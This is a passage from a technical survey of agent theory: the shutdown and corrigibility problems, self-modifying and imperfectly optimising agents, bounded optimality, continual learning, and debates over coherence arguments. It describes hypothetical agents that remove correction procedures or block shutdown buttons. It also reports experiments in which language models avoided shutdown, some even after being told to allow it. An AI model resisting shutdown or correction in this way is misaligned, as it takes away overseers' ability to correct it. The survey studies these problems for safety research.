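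Like utility indifference, this makes the agent plan as though the correction will not happen. The ignorant agent makes the same kind of error about its own rewrites, which is dangerous, but here the designer wants the error because an agent that gives no weight to a correction has no reason to resist it. Hudson's version also appears to avoid the coin problem. It assumes that the agent refuses the update, not that nobody presses the button, so building the arm does not improve the outcome after tails.

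#### How general the problem is

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that the case for expecting dangerous resistance to shutdown needs further assumptions. An agent may have several goals, including respect for human preferences, and an existential catastrophe would obstruct many of them, so we can't assume the agent would resist shutdown in exactly the situations where its actions would lead to one.

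Thorstad also examines a theorem by Elliott Thornley about an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, prevent someone from pressing it, or press it. Under six assumptions, an agent that prefers its prospects with the button unpressed to its prospects with the button pressed will reliably prevent the press. One assumption is that the agent is indifferent between histories that differ only in what it did to the button. A history utility function need not satisfy this, because its input includes the agent's actions. It could give 0 to any history in which the robot blocks the button, just as it gives 0 after "cover". But this protects only against the kinds of interference that the designer listed.

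Thorstad's example of a more natural exception is a dog that wants to eat something unpleasant but drops it when asked. Likewise, an agent might generally prefer to keep working but prefer to stop when asked. In the formal setting, the request is a percept, so a utility function can favour stopping after it. This doesn't settle how much utility stopping should have, which is the problem of choosing $c$.

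Experiments on language models give mixed evidence about whether they resist shutdown. Thorstad describes a test in which thirteen models solved maths problems and learned partway through that their next request for a problem would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models, all released in 2025, avoided the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When told to allow it, two of them avoided it 0% and 2% of the time, but the third still did so 72% of the time. In another study, resistance disappeared when researchers explained how the models should shut down, or why. Thorstad points out that the tests involved no serious harm, and that such results may partly reflect unclear instructions.

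### Learning a utility function

A designer who is unsure what people want may prefer an agent that learns its utility function over time. Everitt and colleagues warn that a realistic agent may interfere with this learning. If learning means replacing $u_1$ with a better function later, the agent will judge the replacement by $u_1$ and try to prevent it.

Suppose the caretaker wants a polished floor with 60% probability and a matt one with 40% probability. Providing the right finish earns 1 per step, and asking the caretaker takes one step that earns nothing. A designer gives the robot a utility function that values only polished floors, and a procedure that replaces this function if the caretaker asks for matt. Under the initial function, polishing without asking is worth 10. Asking is worth only $0.9 \times 0.6 \times 10 = 5.4$, because a matt floor has no value under that function. The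 robot will therefore delete the procedure if it can.

The designer can avoid this by putting the uncertainty into the utility function. The function then stays the same, and only the robot's beliefs about the caretaker change. Polishing without asking is now worth 6 and asking first is worth 9, so the robot asks. Demski and Garrabrant describe Dewey's learning agents as working this way, with an estimation method that people specify in advance.

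But the method itself may be wrong, and the agent will then resist correction. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent whose goal is to make people feel satisfied. Its designers expect to correct it by expressing dissatisfaction. The agent might instead study which drugs make people most satisfied, and prevent anyone from turning it off before it could administer them. Demski and Garrabrant add that even an agent that correctly identifies human preferences might try to change them into ones that are easier to satisfy.

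Exploration is vulnerable for a similar reason. Designers often make an agent take occasional random actions to help it discover mistakes in its belief. If the robot had a 1% chance of covering its camera at each step, its expected utility would fall from 8 to about 7.27, because covering the camera once would lose it all utility from then on. A realistic robot would therefore remove the random actions. This is reasonable if its belief is accurate, but if the belief is wrong, the robot may lose its chance to find out.

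An agent can also become harder to correct through changes that don't affect its goal. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) examines agents that can edit how they learn, including which hypotheses they consider and their update rule. An edit that raises utility now may leave the agent unable to generalize correctly from limited later feedback. People could still send corrections, but they would no longer have the intended effect.

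### When the agent is part of its environment

The theorem about realistic agents assumes that self-modification doesn't affect percepts. Suppose the caretaker can read the robot's code and promises to hire a professional cleaner, and to remove the camera's cover, if the robot changes its utility function to the constant 1. The robot would then observe a tidy room at every later step. By the original function, changing is worth $0.8 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9.8$ and refusing is worth 8. A realistic agent would therefore accept the offer, giving up its original goal because doing so better achieves that goal.

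Everitt and colleagues justify the assumption by supposing that the agent's internals have some integrity, so the environment can't react to them. But others can inspect a real robot's code, and changing its hardware can affect what it observes. *Artificial Agency Program* (2026) models this formally. Each action has one part that acts on the environment and another that can change the agent's own capacities, such as how much its sensors take in, so choosing a better sensor changes what the agent observes later.

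Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the wider problem with two characters. Alexei, who resembles AIXI, plays a video game. He acts on it only through a controller, observes it only on a screen, and can hold every possible version of it in his head. Emmy, who resembles a robot, lives inside the world she is trying to change. She has no fixed controller or screen, is smaller than her world and made of the same materials, and can reason about herself and alter herself.

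A realistic agent compares its possible successors by calculating what each would do. But it can't predict in detail what a successor more intelligent than itself would do, so it has to trust that successor on other grounds. Demski and Garrabrant describe two ways this can fail. Agents that trust their future selves because they trust their own reasoning run into logical inconsistency, while agents that trust them without a reason may put off a task forever, since they can always do it later.

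#### Choosing between actions

Defining performance this way requires comparing what would happen under different policies, including ones the agent will not follow. This comparison is easy for Alexei, because the game responds in a definite way to any sequence of buttons. But Emmy's choice is a fact about her world. If she knows she will not take an action, she assigns it probability 0, and calculating the expected utility given that action means dividing 0 by 0.

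Demski and Garrabrant show how this can lead an agent to choose the worse of two options. The agent can take \$5 or \$10, wants as much money as possible, and knows its own program. It searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the \$5, I get $x$, and if I take the \$10, I get $y$". It takes the \$5 if it finds a proof of such a statement with $x$ greater than $y$, and otherwise takes the \$10.

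If the agent found a proof of the statement "if I take the \$5, I get \$5, and if I take the \$10, I get nothing", it would take the \$5. The first half of the statement would then be true, and so would the second, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. The agent can work this out, so it can prove that if the statement is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, whenever one can prove this about a statement, one can prove the statement itself. With enough time, the agent therefore finds the proof and takes the \$5.

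An agent that is uncertain about its own actions may still have to work out what they imply. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* studies agents that predict their own actions as well as their percepts. Each hypothesis such an agent considers describes a whole universe that includes the agent, so it can treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do.

Suppose two robots with the same program share a hallway. Each gets 3 if both clean it and 1 if neither does. If only one cleans, that robot gets 0 and the other gets 4. Each robot thinks the other will make the same choice with probability $p$. A robot that treats its own choice as evidence of the other's expects $3p$ from cleaning and $p + 4(1-p) = 4 - 3p$ from not cleaning, so it cleans if $p$ is more than 2/3. But a robot that considers only what its choice causes treats the other's action as already settled.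 It doesn't clean, because not cleaning earns 1 more whatever the other robot does.

These approaches are known as evidential and causal decision theory. Both robots maximise the expected value of the same utility function, but they act differently because they use different probabilities. When an agent is part of the world it predicts, determining its expected performance requires a rule for whether and how an action changes the probabilities of things it doesn't cause, as well as a true utility function and a belief about the world.

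#### Embedded versions of AIXI

In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) test the most direct way of making AIXI part of its world. They replace its belief about percepts given actions with a single belief about the whole sequence of actions and percepts. The resulting agent, joint AIXI, treats its own actions as evidence for or against its hypotheses.

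This can prevent it from learning even a simple rule. In one environment, the actions are 0 and 1, and the reward always equals the latest action. Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never becomes reliably certain of this rule. These sequences are uncomputable, and the proof treats them as if an adversary had chosen them. Joint AIXI may never produce such a sequence itself, so it remains open whether the failure would occur in practice. Rescaling the belief so that its probabilities add up to 1 lets the agent learn any deterministic environment, whatever actions it takes.

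Other versions change more of the theory. Self-AIXI is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment, and plans only one step ahead. In a model by Orseau and Ring, the agent is a collection of bits in the memory of the machine that computes the world. Wyeth and Hutter accept that this model captures every problem of being part of the environment, but doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful.

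Wyeth and Hutter favour reflective AIXI, whose hypotheses can describe agents as powerful as itself. Ordinary AIXI can't do this, because it is uncomputable and considers only environments that a program can at least approximate. Reflective AIXI uses a "reflective oracle", a device that answers questions about programs that can consult the same device. The agent can then treat its own actions as events it can predict, and a program can approximate its behaviour in the limit. But the theory still assumes unlimited computing power, and they say it is unclear how such an agent would treat the possibility of improving itself.

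## Agents that optimise imperfectly

The theorem about realistic agents guarantees that the initial utility function is protected only for an agent that starts with an optimal policy. Real agents don't have one, because they miscalculate, misjudge the world or run out of time. Tětek and colleagues asked how much utility such an agent can lose, and whether it loses more when it can rewrite itself.

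### Four kinds of error

An agent can choose badly, or it can choose well using faulty knowledge, where knowledge means its utility function, belief and discount factor.

An ε-optimiser chooses slightly badly. An agent with policy $\pi$ is an ε-optimiser for a history $h$ if

$$V^{\pi}(h) \ge V^*(h) - \epsilon,$$

so from that history onwards it gives up at most $\epsilon$ of the expected utility it could have had.

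The other three agents maximise perfectly but start from wrong premises. A misaligned agent's per-step utility function differs from the correct one by at most $\epsilon$ on every history. An ignorant agent's probabilities for the next percept are off by at most $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, for example, the robot might believe that cleaning keeps the room tidy 79% of the time when the true figure is 80%. An impatient agent's discount factor $\gamma$ is lower than the correct one, $\gamma^*$.

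The examples below mostly use $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$. The most that any agent can earn is then 100.

### How a tiny loss becomes a large one

Suppose that at step $t$ an agent's policy gives up an expected $\delta$ of the utility still to come. From step 1, everything after step $t$ carries an extra factor of $\gamma^{t-1}$, so this loss counts as only $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$. If the agent was an ε-optimiser at the start, then $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$ is at most $\epsilon$. No agent can lose more than the maximum total, so

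$$\delta \le \min\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}}, \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

The first term grows exponentially and doubles every 69 steps.

| Step | 1 | 101 | 501 | 801 | 918 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest expected loss, out of 100 | 0.01 | 0.027 | 1.5 | 31 | 100 |

Tětek and colleagues construct an agent that comes within a factor of $\gamma$ of this bound. In their example, one action earns 1 and the other earns 0. At each step the agent switches to a new policy. The first 917 policies choose the good action and all later ones choose the bad action, so the agent earns nothing from step 918 onwards. At the start this plan is still worth 99.99, because the endless run of bad actions has a total weight of less than 0.01.

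Greater accuracy delays the collapse, but not by much. Reducing $\epsilon$ ten-thousandfold, from 0.01 to 0.000001, only doubles the time before the bound reaches 100, to about 1,834 steps. Heavier discounting makes the collapse happen sooner. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the bound reaches its maximum of 10 by step 67.

The bound applies to the average over histories, so an agent can lose almost everything much earlier in an unlikely case. Suppose the first percept is a strange one with probability 0.0001, and the agent would respond to it by choosing bad actions forever. After that percept it loses 99, but its expected loss at the start is only 0.0099, so it is still an ε-optimiser. (The printed version of this example attaches the bad behaviour to the common percept, which would make the loss far too large.)

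The agent that stops working at step 918 is almost perfect by the usual measure of performance, scoring 99.99 out of 100. Tětek and colleagues accept that someone who cares only about discounted utility has no reason to worry about this. But a designer may have added the discount factor for convenience, perhaps because planning for the distant future takes too much computation. That designer may still want the floor clean at step 918, and would then consider the agent a complete failure despite its score.

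The decline also doesn't require self-modification, since a single fixed policy can work for 917 steps and then stop. Tětek and colleagues compare the self-modifying agent with one that stays within $\epsilon$ of the best after every history, which naturally describes a program that plans afresh at each step with the same accuracy. An agent that can rewrite itself may delete the planner, and a guarantee that held at the start then implies little about later steps. If every policy the agent adopts is an ε-optimiser when adopted and at every later step, the loss never exceeds $\epsilon$, however often the agent rewrites itself.

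Guarantees about learning can also fail when an agent changes its own learning process based on limited evidence. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) proves that the standard "probably approximately correct" guarantees still hold for such an agent if and only if there is a fixed limit on the capacity of all the models it could ever switch to. Capacity measures how wide a range of patterns a set of models can fit. An agent that keeps moving to more flexible models can fit its past data ever more closely and still predict badly.

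### Perfect choices from faulty knowledge

An agent with faulty knowledge still chooses what it judges best, so it never adopts a policy that it considers worse. This is why the bounds for the other three errors don't grow with time.

| Error | Largest loss | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Utility function off by $\epsilon$ | $\dfrac{2\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$ | 2 |
| Belief off by $\epsilon$ | $\dfrac{2}{1-\gamma} - \dfrac{2}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon)}$ | 99.5 |
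| Discount factor $\gamma$ instead of $\gamma^*$ | about $\dfrac{2(\gamma^*)^{n}-1}{1-\gamma^*}$, where $n = -1/\log_2\gamma$ | 87, for $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\gamma^* = 0.99$ |

The bound for a wrong utility function comes from adding up the errors. If each step's utility is off by at most 0.01, the value of a whole policy is off by at most $0.01 \times 100 = 1$. The agent may overrate its own policy by 1 and underrate the best one by 1, so it can lose up to 2. It loses the full 2 if one action truly earns 1, another earns 0.98, and the agent takes the worse one forever, which it may do if its utility function assigns 0.99 to both. If the errors are random, the average loss in the same environment is 0.5.

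The loss bound of 2 depends on the utility function being nearly right on every history, including the strange ones that a capable agent might bring about. A function that counts "tidy" percepts may be accurate while the robot's camera faces the floor, but it can be off by 1 per step once the robot turns the camera to a clean wall. Then $\epsilon$ is 1 and the formula gives 200, so the theorem guarantees nothing.

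Errors in belief do more damage because they compound. If the probabilities for each step are off by 1%, the probabilities for a run of 100 steps can be off by up to 63%. Suppose a robot earns 1 per step until it breaks a lamp and 0 from then on. Dusting gently never breaks the lamp, while dusting quickly breaks it 2% of the time. If the robot believes that each method breaks it 1% of the time, it has no reason to prefer the gentle one. Over 100 steps, a robot that always dusts quickly earns about 43 on average, out of a possible 100.

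This example follows a construction by Tětek and colleagues, who prove that their bound of 99.5 is at most twice the true worst case. They also show that random errors of the same size can cause an average loss of about 11. The belief would have to be about a hundred times more accurate to bring the worst-case bound down to 2, the same as for a utility function that is off by 0.01. A constant bound is not necessarily safer, because the bound on the self-modifying ε-optimiser is lower than the bound on the ignorant agent for the first 900 steps.

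An impatient agent loses most when it gives up a long future for a short present. With $\gamma = 0.9$, its effective horizon is seven steps, so it prefers seven perfect steps followed by nothing to seven empty steps followed by perfect ones forever. With the correct discount factor of 0.99, its choice is worth about 7 and the alternative about 93. The number $n$ in the table is this horizon before rounding up. (The paper's simplified formula lacks the minus sign in $n$.)

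For an agent with several of these faults, Tětek and colleagues add the separate bounds together.

### What the worst cases assume

Tětek and colleagues stress that an agent within these error limits will not necessarily perform this badly. They study worst cases because people would want a guarantee before trusting a powerful system. They also list ten assumptions behind their results.

Several of these assumptions make the agent look worse than a real one would. The agent can rewrite itself in any way at any moment. Its errors can take the most harmful form that their size allows, whereas in practice large errors might be rare and small ones might partly cancel. The run never ends, but in a run of 200 steps the bound for the ε-optimiser would reach only about 0.07. The agent is also never corrected. A caretaker could interrupt the decline by reinstalling the original program, although the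 agent might resist for the reasons given in the previous section.

The model also rules out a penalty for rewriting, which perfect agents don't need but which might prevent the decline in imperfect ones.

The remaining assumptions come from the standard setting: utility per step is bounded, future utility is discounted, the discounting is exponential, and a boundary separates the agent from its environment. Tětek and colleagues consider the boundary and the finite value of the future the most basic of all the assumptions. Without the boundary, it isn't clear what would count as self-modification.

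They suspect that many realistic models of imperfect agents would show the same exponential decline, but say this needs checking. They also ask whether an agent that knew its own limitations would be more reluctant to rewrite itself. In their model such knowledge might not help, because the agent's reasoning about its errors would contain errors of the same size.

Another response is to measure success without giving later events less weight. *General agents contain world models* (2025) considers agents whose success rate on goals such as repairing a machine or alerting an engineer falls short of the best possible rate by at most a fixed fraction. If the best agent succeeds 80% of the time and the fraction is a tenth, the agent succeeds at least 72% of the time. An agent that stopped halfway through a long task would fail it, so late failures count as much as early ones. However, the guarantee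 covers only goals up to a chosen depth, roughly the number of sub-goals in a row, and the agent may do anything on deeper goals.

### The best program for a given machine

All these bounds compare a real agent with a perfect one that may be impossible to run on any computer. Russell and Subramanian found three standards of rationality inadequate and proposed a different comparison.

The definition of perfect rationality leaves out the time needed to find the best action. Calculative rationality requires only that the agent find the right answer eventually. A chess program can meet this standard and still take $10^{50}$ times too long to move. Metalevel rationality requires the agent to pick the best series of computations before each decision, but picking them also takes time and is often harder than the original problem.

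Their own standard, bounded optimality, applies to the whole program. Let $M$ be a machine, $\mathcal{L}_M$ the set of programs it can run, and $V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$ the expected utility of running program $l$ in the environments $\mathbf{E}$ that the designer thinks possible. A bounded-optimal agent runs

$$l_{\text{opt}} = \underset{l \in \mathcal{L}_M}{\operatorname{argmax}}\; V(l, M, \mathbf{E}).$$

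Russell and Subramanian illustrate this with a machine that reads the addresses on letters and must send each letter to a bin before the next one arrives. Suppose it can use three procedures, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and produce results worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. The next letter arrives at a random moment within 10 seconds, and an unfinished procedure is worth nothing. The 7-second procedure finishes before the next letter arrives only 30% of the time, so its expected value is $0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.21$.

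| Procedure | Value on this machine | Value on a machine twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds, quality 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| 5 seconds, quality 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| 7 seconds, quality 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.455 |

The 5-second procedure is best on the original machine, and the 7-second one is best on the faster machine. Running several procedures in a row does no better on either. The letters and their values are the same on both, so the best program depends on the hardware as well as the utility function.

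This standard also partly avoids the problem that a best policy may not exist. A machine of fixed size can run only finitely many programs, so if each has a finite expected utility, one of them must have the highest. In the earlier example, the button gives more utility the longer the robot waits to press it. A robot with limited memory can count only up to some number, so there is a limit to how long it can wait and still be sure of pressing the button.

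Finding the best program is hard. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold $2^{67{,}108{,}864}$ different programs, and nobody knows which of them plays the best chess. Russell and Subramanian therefore suggest a looser standard, under which a program is good enough if, on a machine faster by some fixed factor, it would do at least as well as any program on the original machine. For tasks with an unknown deadline, they describe a program that meets this standard by running the best procedure for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, 4, 8 and so on. For the three procedures above, a machine four times as fast is enough.

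The analysis also covers a program that has to learn its procedures from experience. If each learned procedure is within $\epsilon$ of the best one with the same running time, and the program's estimates of quality are off by at most $\epsilon_q$, the loss is at most $\epsilon + 2\epsilon_q$ per task. The factor of 2 arises as before, because the program may overrate one procedure and underrate another. The loss doesn't build up, because each letter is a separate task and a mistake with one doesn't affect the next.

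The program that scores highest on the true utility function does not have to be one that tries to maximise it directly. For example, if a robot can plan only two steps ahead and its charger is ten steps away, a program that also values getting closer to the charger may score higher than one that tries to maximise only the true function.

Theorists still describe agents as having a utility function that they may pursue imperfectly. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) does this, and counts reading observations, choosing computations and updating beliefs as part of the agent's work. An agent may then gain by building something that reduces the work its later decisions take.

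### Agents that never finish learning

Russell and Subramanian noticed that a small program may have no stable best form. If it can't store all the information it needs, it has to keep rewriting itself as what it has stored goes out of date. Research on continual reinforcement learning starts from this situation.

*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) defines a problem as continual if the best agents never stop learning. One can describe any agent as switching between simpler policies, and under the paper's definition it counts as having stopped learning if it settles on one of them for good. Suppose the floor needs mopping in some weeks and vacuuming in others, and a robot can store only one cleaning routine at a time. The best such robot keeps switching. A robot with more memory could store a single policy that covers both cases, so whether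 the problem is continual depends on which agents are available. The paper allows performance to be any bounded statistic of future rewards, such as a discounted sum or an average.

Their definition still relies on a best agent. In *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Bowling and Elelimy (2025) object to judging a continual learner against an optimal policy. They argue that a fixed optimal policy would mark the end of learning, and that nobody can estimate an expected total reward in a world that never returns to its starting point. The first argument applies to policies that depend on a limited summary of the past. A best policy over complete histories already includes all useful learning, but an agent much smaller than its world can't store such a policy.

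Bowling and Elelimy keep histories and replace the optimal policy with a question about regret. At each step the agent's learning rule $\sigma$ picks a policy from a fixed set. A deviation $\phi$ is a systematic change to those picks, such as "always mop". After each history $h_t$ that the agent actually reaches, they compare the expected discounted reward $G_t$ over the next $H$ steps with and without the deviation, and then average the differences:

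$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\mathbb{E}[G_t \mid \phi(\sigma), h_t] - \mathbb{E}[G_t \mid \sigma, h_t]\Big).$$

An agent is called hindsight rational if this average goes to 0 for every deviation in a chosen set, whatever the environment. The discount restarts at each history, so later situations count as much as early ones.

This makes a large difference to the agent that works for 917 steps and then stops. Its discounted score at the start is almost perfect, but after step 917 the deviation "always take the good action" would gain it nearly 100 at every step. Its average regret is about 92 over 10,000 steps and keeps rising towards 100 after that.

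The measure can also miss lasting damage. Suppose a robot ruins the floor at step 1, so that no policy can earn anything afterwards. The robot incurs regret only for that step. From then on, both the robot and every deviation earn nothing, so its average regret goes to 0. A discounted score or an average reward would reflect the damage. Bowling and Elelimy chose this property knowingly, because letting a deviation change later situations would require knowledge of a course of events that never took place.

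Even the milder comparison involves things that didn't happen, but the agent can estimate them if its choices are random enough. If it mops one time in ten, it can weight the results of mopping tenfold to estimate what always mopping would have earned. Estimates for a longer series of choices are noisier because they need larger weights.

Bowling and Elelimy concede that regret doesn't rank agents. If two robots get into different situations, the one with less regret may only have had fewer good options. Regret can show whether a robot is adapting well to its circumstances, but a buyer choosing between two robots would need another measure.

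Rojas and Lee (2025), in *Ergodic Risk Measures*, keep a single score but question whether an agent should judge it only by its expected value. They want a continual learner to account for risk as well as the average outcome, while using limited memory and continuing to respond to new observations. They argue that the usual time-consistent risk measures rule out this continued response, because new observations could not change how the agent ranks its options. That claim seems too strong, since the ordinary expectation is itself time-consistent, and an agent that maximises it changes its choices whenever it learns something relevant.

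All of this work uses a utility function. Bowling and Elelimy assume that the agent's goal satisfies the five axioms behind the Markov reward theorem, so a reward function exists and regret is a difference between two expected sums of reward. They drop the maximum over all policies, and with it the ranking of agents.

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) challenge the idea of one true function more directly in *Position*. They argue that systems which still receive a reward signal after deployment should keep learning from it, and they recommend evaluating these systems by deviation regret. One of their examples is Lyft's system for matching drivers with riders, which learns while in use. Each match moves a driver and so changes which matches are possible next. The system brought in more than \$30 million in extra revenue a year.

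Behdin and colleagues include changes in the goal itself among their reasons for continued learning, as when regulations or a company's priorities shift. A fixed function on histories can accommodate such a change if the designer foresaw it and the agent receives it as a percept, such as a caretaker's request for a matt floor. If nobody foresaw the change, the old and new functions may rank the same two robots differently. Regret doesn't help to choose between the two functions, because calculating it also requires a reward function.

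## Whether the assumption rules out any behaviour

The theory usually starts from a utility function and looks for the policy that maximises it. An observer of a working robot has to work backwards from the robot's behaviour to a utility function it might be maximising. If the robot follows a deterministic policy, such a function always exists, however pointless the behaviour looks.

### A utility function for every policy

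Let $\pi$ be any policy that picks a single action after each history. As Everitt and colleagues point out, $\pi$ is optimal for the per-step utility function

$$u^{\pi}(h_t) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a_t = \pi(h_{t-1}), \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

No step can earn more than 1, so no policy can earn more than $1/(1-\gamma)$ in total. The policy $\pi$ earns 1 at every step, whatever percepts arrive, so it reaches this maximum.

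The proof uses no facts about the environment, so $\pi$ is optimal under every belief and discount factor. A policy that acts differently on a history it might reach earns strictly less. The function also meets the formal conditions of the standard assumption, since the total is bounded, discounted and continuous.

Shah (2018) builds an argument about AI risk on this construction in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*. One example is a robot that constantly twitches. Suppose its motor jerks left or right at each step, following a list that someone made earlier by tossing a coin: left, right, right, left, and so on. Its utility is 1 when the latest jerk matches the list and 0 otherwise. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the robot scores the full 10. A robot that jerks the wrong way only at step 4 scores $10 - 0.9^3$, or about 9.27. One that tosses a fresh coin at each step scores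 5 on average, and one that stands still scores 0.

Other utility functions would fit the twitching just as well. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, mentions a creature that wants the universe to unfold exactly as it does, twitches included, and another that is indifferent between all outcomes.

The construction needs a small change if runs can end. Suppose the next jerk on the list would break the robot for good. Making that jerk earns 1 and then nothing, while standing still earns 0 now and up to $0.9 \times 10 = 9$ later, so following the list is no longer optimal. The changed function gives 0 at every step after the first departure from the list. Standing still is then worth 0 and the jerk is still worth 1, so the robot maximises expected utility by breaking itself, which shows that an agent can maximise expected utility without trying to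 survive.

Randomised policies are a partial exception. Suppose a robot cleans with probability 0.7 and covers its camera with probability 0.3, choosing independently at each step. The expected utility of this policy is an average of the expected utilities of deterministic policies, so it can't exceed the highest of them. The randomised policy can tie for best, as it does when every history has the same utility, but it can't be the only best policy. The assumption therefore rules out an agent that does strictly better by randomising than it could with any deterministic policy.

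### Outcomes described in enough detail

Philosophers knew a version of this result before anyone applied it to AI. John Broome gave the example of Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to climbing in the Alps because heights frighten him, and prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers climbing to staying at home, because refusing the climb would be cowardly. These preferences are circular, which violates Transitivity.

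Maurice can reply that staying at home is cowardly only when the alternative is the Alps, so "home instead of Rome" and "home instead of the Alps" are different outcomes. With four outcomes rather than three, his preferences form an ordinary ranking, from best to worst: home instead of Rome, Rome, the Alps, home instead of the Alps.

James Dreier observed that anyone can use this defence after any sequence of choices. If a person picks X over Y on Monday, Y over Z on Tuesday and Z over X on Wednesday, a defender can say that Monday's Y was a different outcome from Tuesday's. Dreier wrote that describing outcomes this finely "threatens to trivialize the axioms". Broome proposes treating two outcomes as different only if it would be rational to prefer one to the other. Dreier proposes asking people whether they had the finer distinction in mind. Both remedies require information beyond the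 person's choices.

A history already includes the fine description. No history occurs twice in a run, so an agent never faces the same pair of options twice. The trader who pays three cents to exchange wax in a circle ends with the wax it started with, but its history now contains three trades, and it may value trades. Grace compares this to a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays again to fly home. The airline hasn't exploited the traveller, who wanted to visit Paris for a while.

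The axioms still restrict preferences. The variance-averse agent described earlier violates Independence, and no utility function represents all its rankings of lotteries. But every deterministic policy it might follow is optimal for some history utility function. A policy specifies only the agent's choice in each situation, not how it would rank the options it didn't choose or never had.

### What the claim predicts

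The cleaning robot has $2^{21}$ possible policies for its first three steps, each made up of 21 choices. Someone who watches one run learns only three of those choices, which leaves $2^{18}$, or 262,144, policies that fit what they saw. Each of these is optimal for some utility function over histories, so learning that the robot maximises such a function doesn't eliminate any of them.

Knowing which function the robot maximises does rule out some behaviour. If it earns 1 for a "tidy" percept as long as it has never covered its camera, it will clean or, if it can turn the camera, point it at a clean wall. An observer who saw it cover the camera even once could reject the claim that it maximises this function.

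Some arguments about AI risk move from the weaker claim to the stronger one. They use the disputed coherence theorems to show that a very intelligent system would maximise expected utility, then conclude that it would gather resources, protect its goals and endanger people.

Shah accepts the conclusion about expected utility for the sake of argument and rejects the rest. The twitching robot maximises expected utility, and so do an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with "A" and one that follows a randomly generated policy. None of them gathers resources, and nobody can exploit them. Stephen Omohundro argues in a well-known paper that AI systems will acquire resources and guard their goals, but he defines an artificial intelligence as a system with goals, so goal-directedness is a premise of his argument.

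Shah makes a similar point about the fear that a slightly wrong utility function would lead to catastrophe. A function that mistakenly gives 1 to a history in which someone stubs a toe is slightly wrong but does little harm. The fear makes sense for functions that are wrong about something broad, such as whether people care that their experiences reflect reality, and those functions already describe goals.

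Shah grants that nobody would build a superintelligent twitching robot. An agent with an explicit utility function would also usually behave as though it had a goal, because people can only write down fairly simple functions. But these are facts about people and the machines they build, and the axioms don't imply them.

Some critics answer that the theory was meant only for agents with goals, and that expected utility is the right model once someone assumes goals. Shah agrees as long as the goals are simple. The theorems then describe how an agent with goals should choose between uncertain prospects, but they can't be used to infer that a clever system has goals.

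### Preferences inside the agent

Grace objects that an argument about what is logically possible misses the practical question. Even if the axioms exclude no behaviour, they may make some kinds of behaviour more likely. The axioms also apply to what an agent prefers and believes, which an observer can't always tell from its movements.

Grace imagines a twitching creature called Alex. An observer can describe Alex as wanting exactly those twitches, but Alex may in fact want other things that are inconsistent with each other. If Alex notices the conflict and can resolve it, its behaviour will change. Grace compares this to two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple is happy to sit and talk. In the other car, one person wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. Both cars are standing still, but the quarrelling couple will probably reach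 an agreement and drive off.

In another example, an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for \$5 a week. It upgrades to a \$7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a \$1 discount for limiting the user to evenings. The user now pays \$6 a week for a membership that offers less than the original \$5 one. The program might have wanted exactly this sequence. But if it only wants a good membership and a low price, and weighs the two differently each time, it has a reason to settle on consistent weights. Its designers also have a reason to fix it, and it may lose out to competing programs that waste less.

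Grace expects such repairs to make agents more goal-directed. Suppose an agent will sometimes trade 15 blue balls for a red one and at other times refuses to give more than 10. It is more likely to settle on a rate of about 12 than to acquire a desire for the exact sequence of trades it has already made, because a consistent rate wastes less and so gets it more of what it already wanted. An agent that values a red ball at 15 blue ones on Tuesdays and 10 on other days has no such reason to change, because its preferences are already consistent.

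Nobody knows how strong this pressure is. Grace notes that humans still make inconsistent choices after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution, though engineers can sometimes change a machine much faster.

Grace and Shah mostly resolved their disagreement in the discussion under Grace's post. Grace distinguished weakly having goals, or having some drive towards something at least sometimes, from strongly having them, or pursuing outcomes consistently and effectively. Shah agreed that an agent with weak goals has a reason to develop strong ones, but doubted that intelligence leads to weak goals. Grace then wrote a summary, AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), which Shah approved. According to the summary, a system that is already minimally goal-directed faces some pressure towards coherence, and arguably towards goals. The argument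 gives no reason to expect a system with no goals at all to acquire them.

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, argued in the same discussion that Grace relies on preferences inside the agent but doesn't define them except in terms of behaviour. He compared expected utility to health points in a computer game, where a character dies when they run out. One could prove theorems about health points, and real people do die of too much damage, but it doesn't follow that real people have health points. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that a theorem showing that doctors should use health points to decide whom to treat first would be a great advance. Ngo agreed that it might help with that decision, but not with designing an artificial liver, which requires knowledge of cells and tissues.

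A caretaker can compare robots by expected utility without a theory of what goes on inside them. But someone who expects a robot to protect its utility function from correction is making a claim about its internal workings, and needs evidence about those workings to support it.

### Simplicity as evidence of a goal

Even if every policy maximises some utility function, that function may not make the behaviour easier to predict. Fernandez proposed in 2019 that a system is goal-directed when the best way to predict it is to model it as maximising expected utility. A person could predict a chess program's next move by working through its code on paper, but looking for a move that helps it win is much quicker. The twitching robot's utility function is useless for prediction because nobody can write it down without first knowing the twitches.

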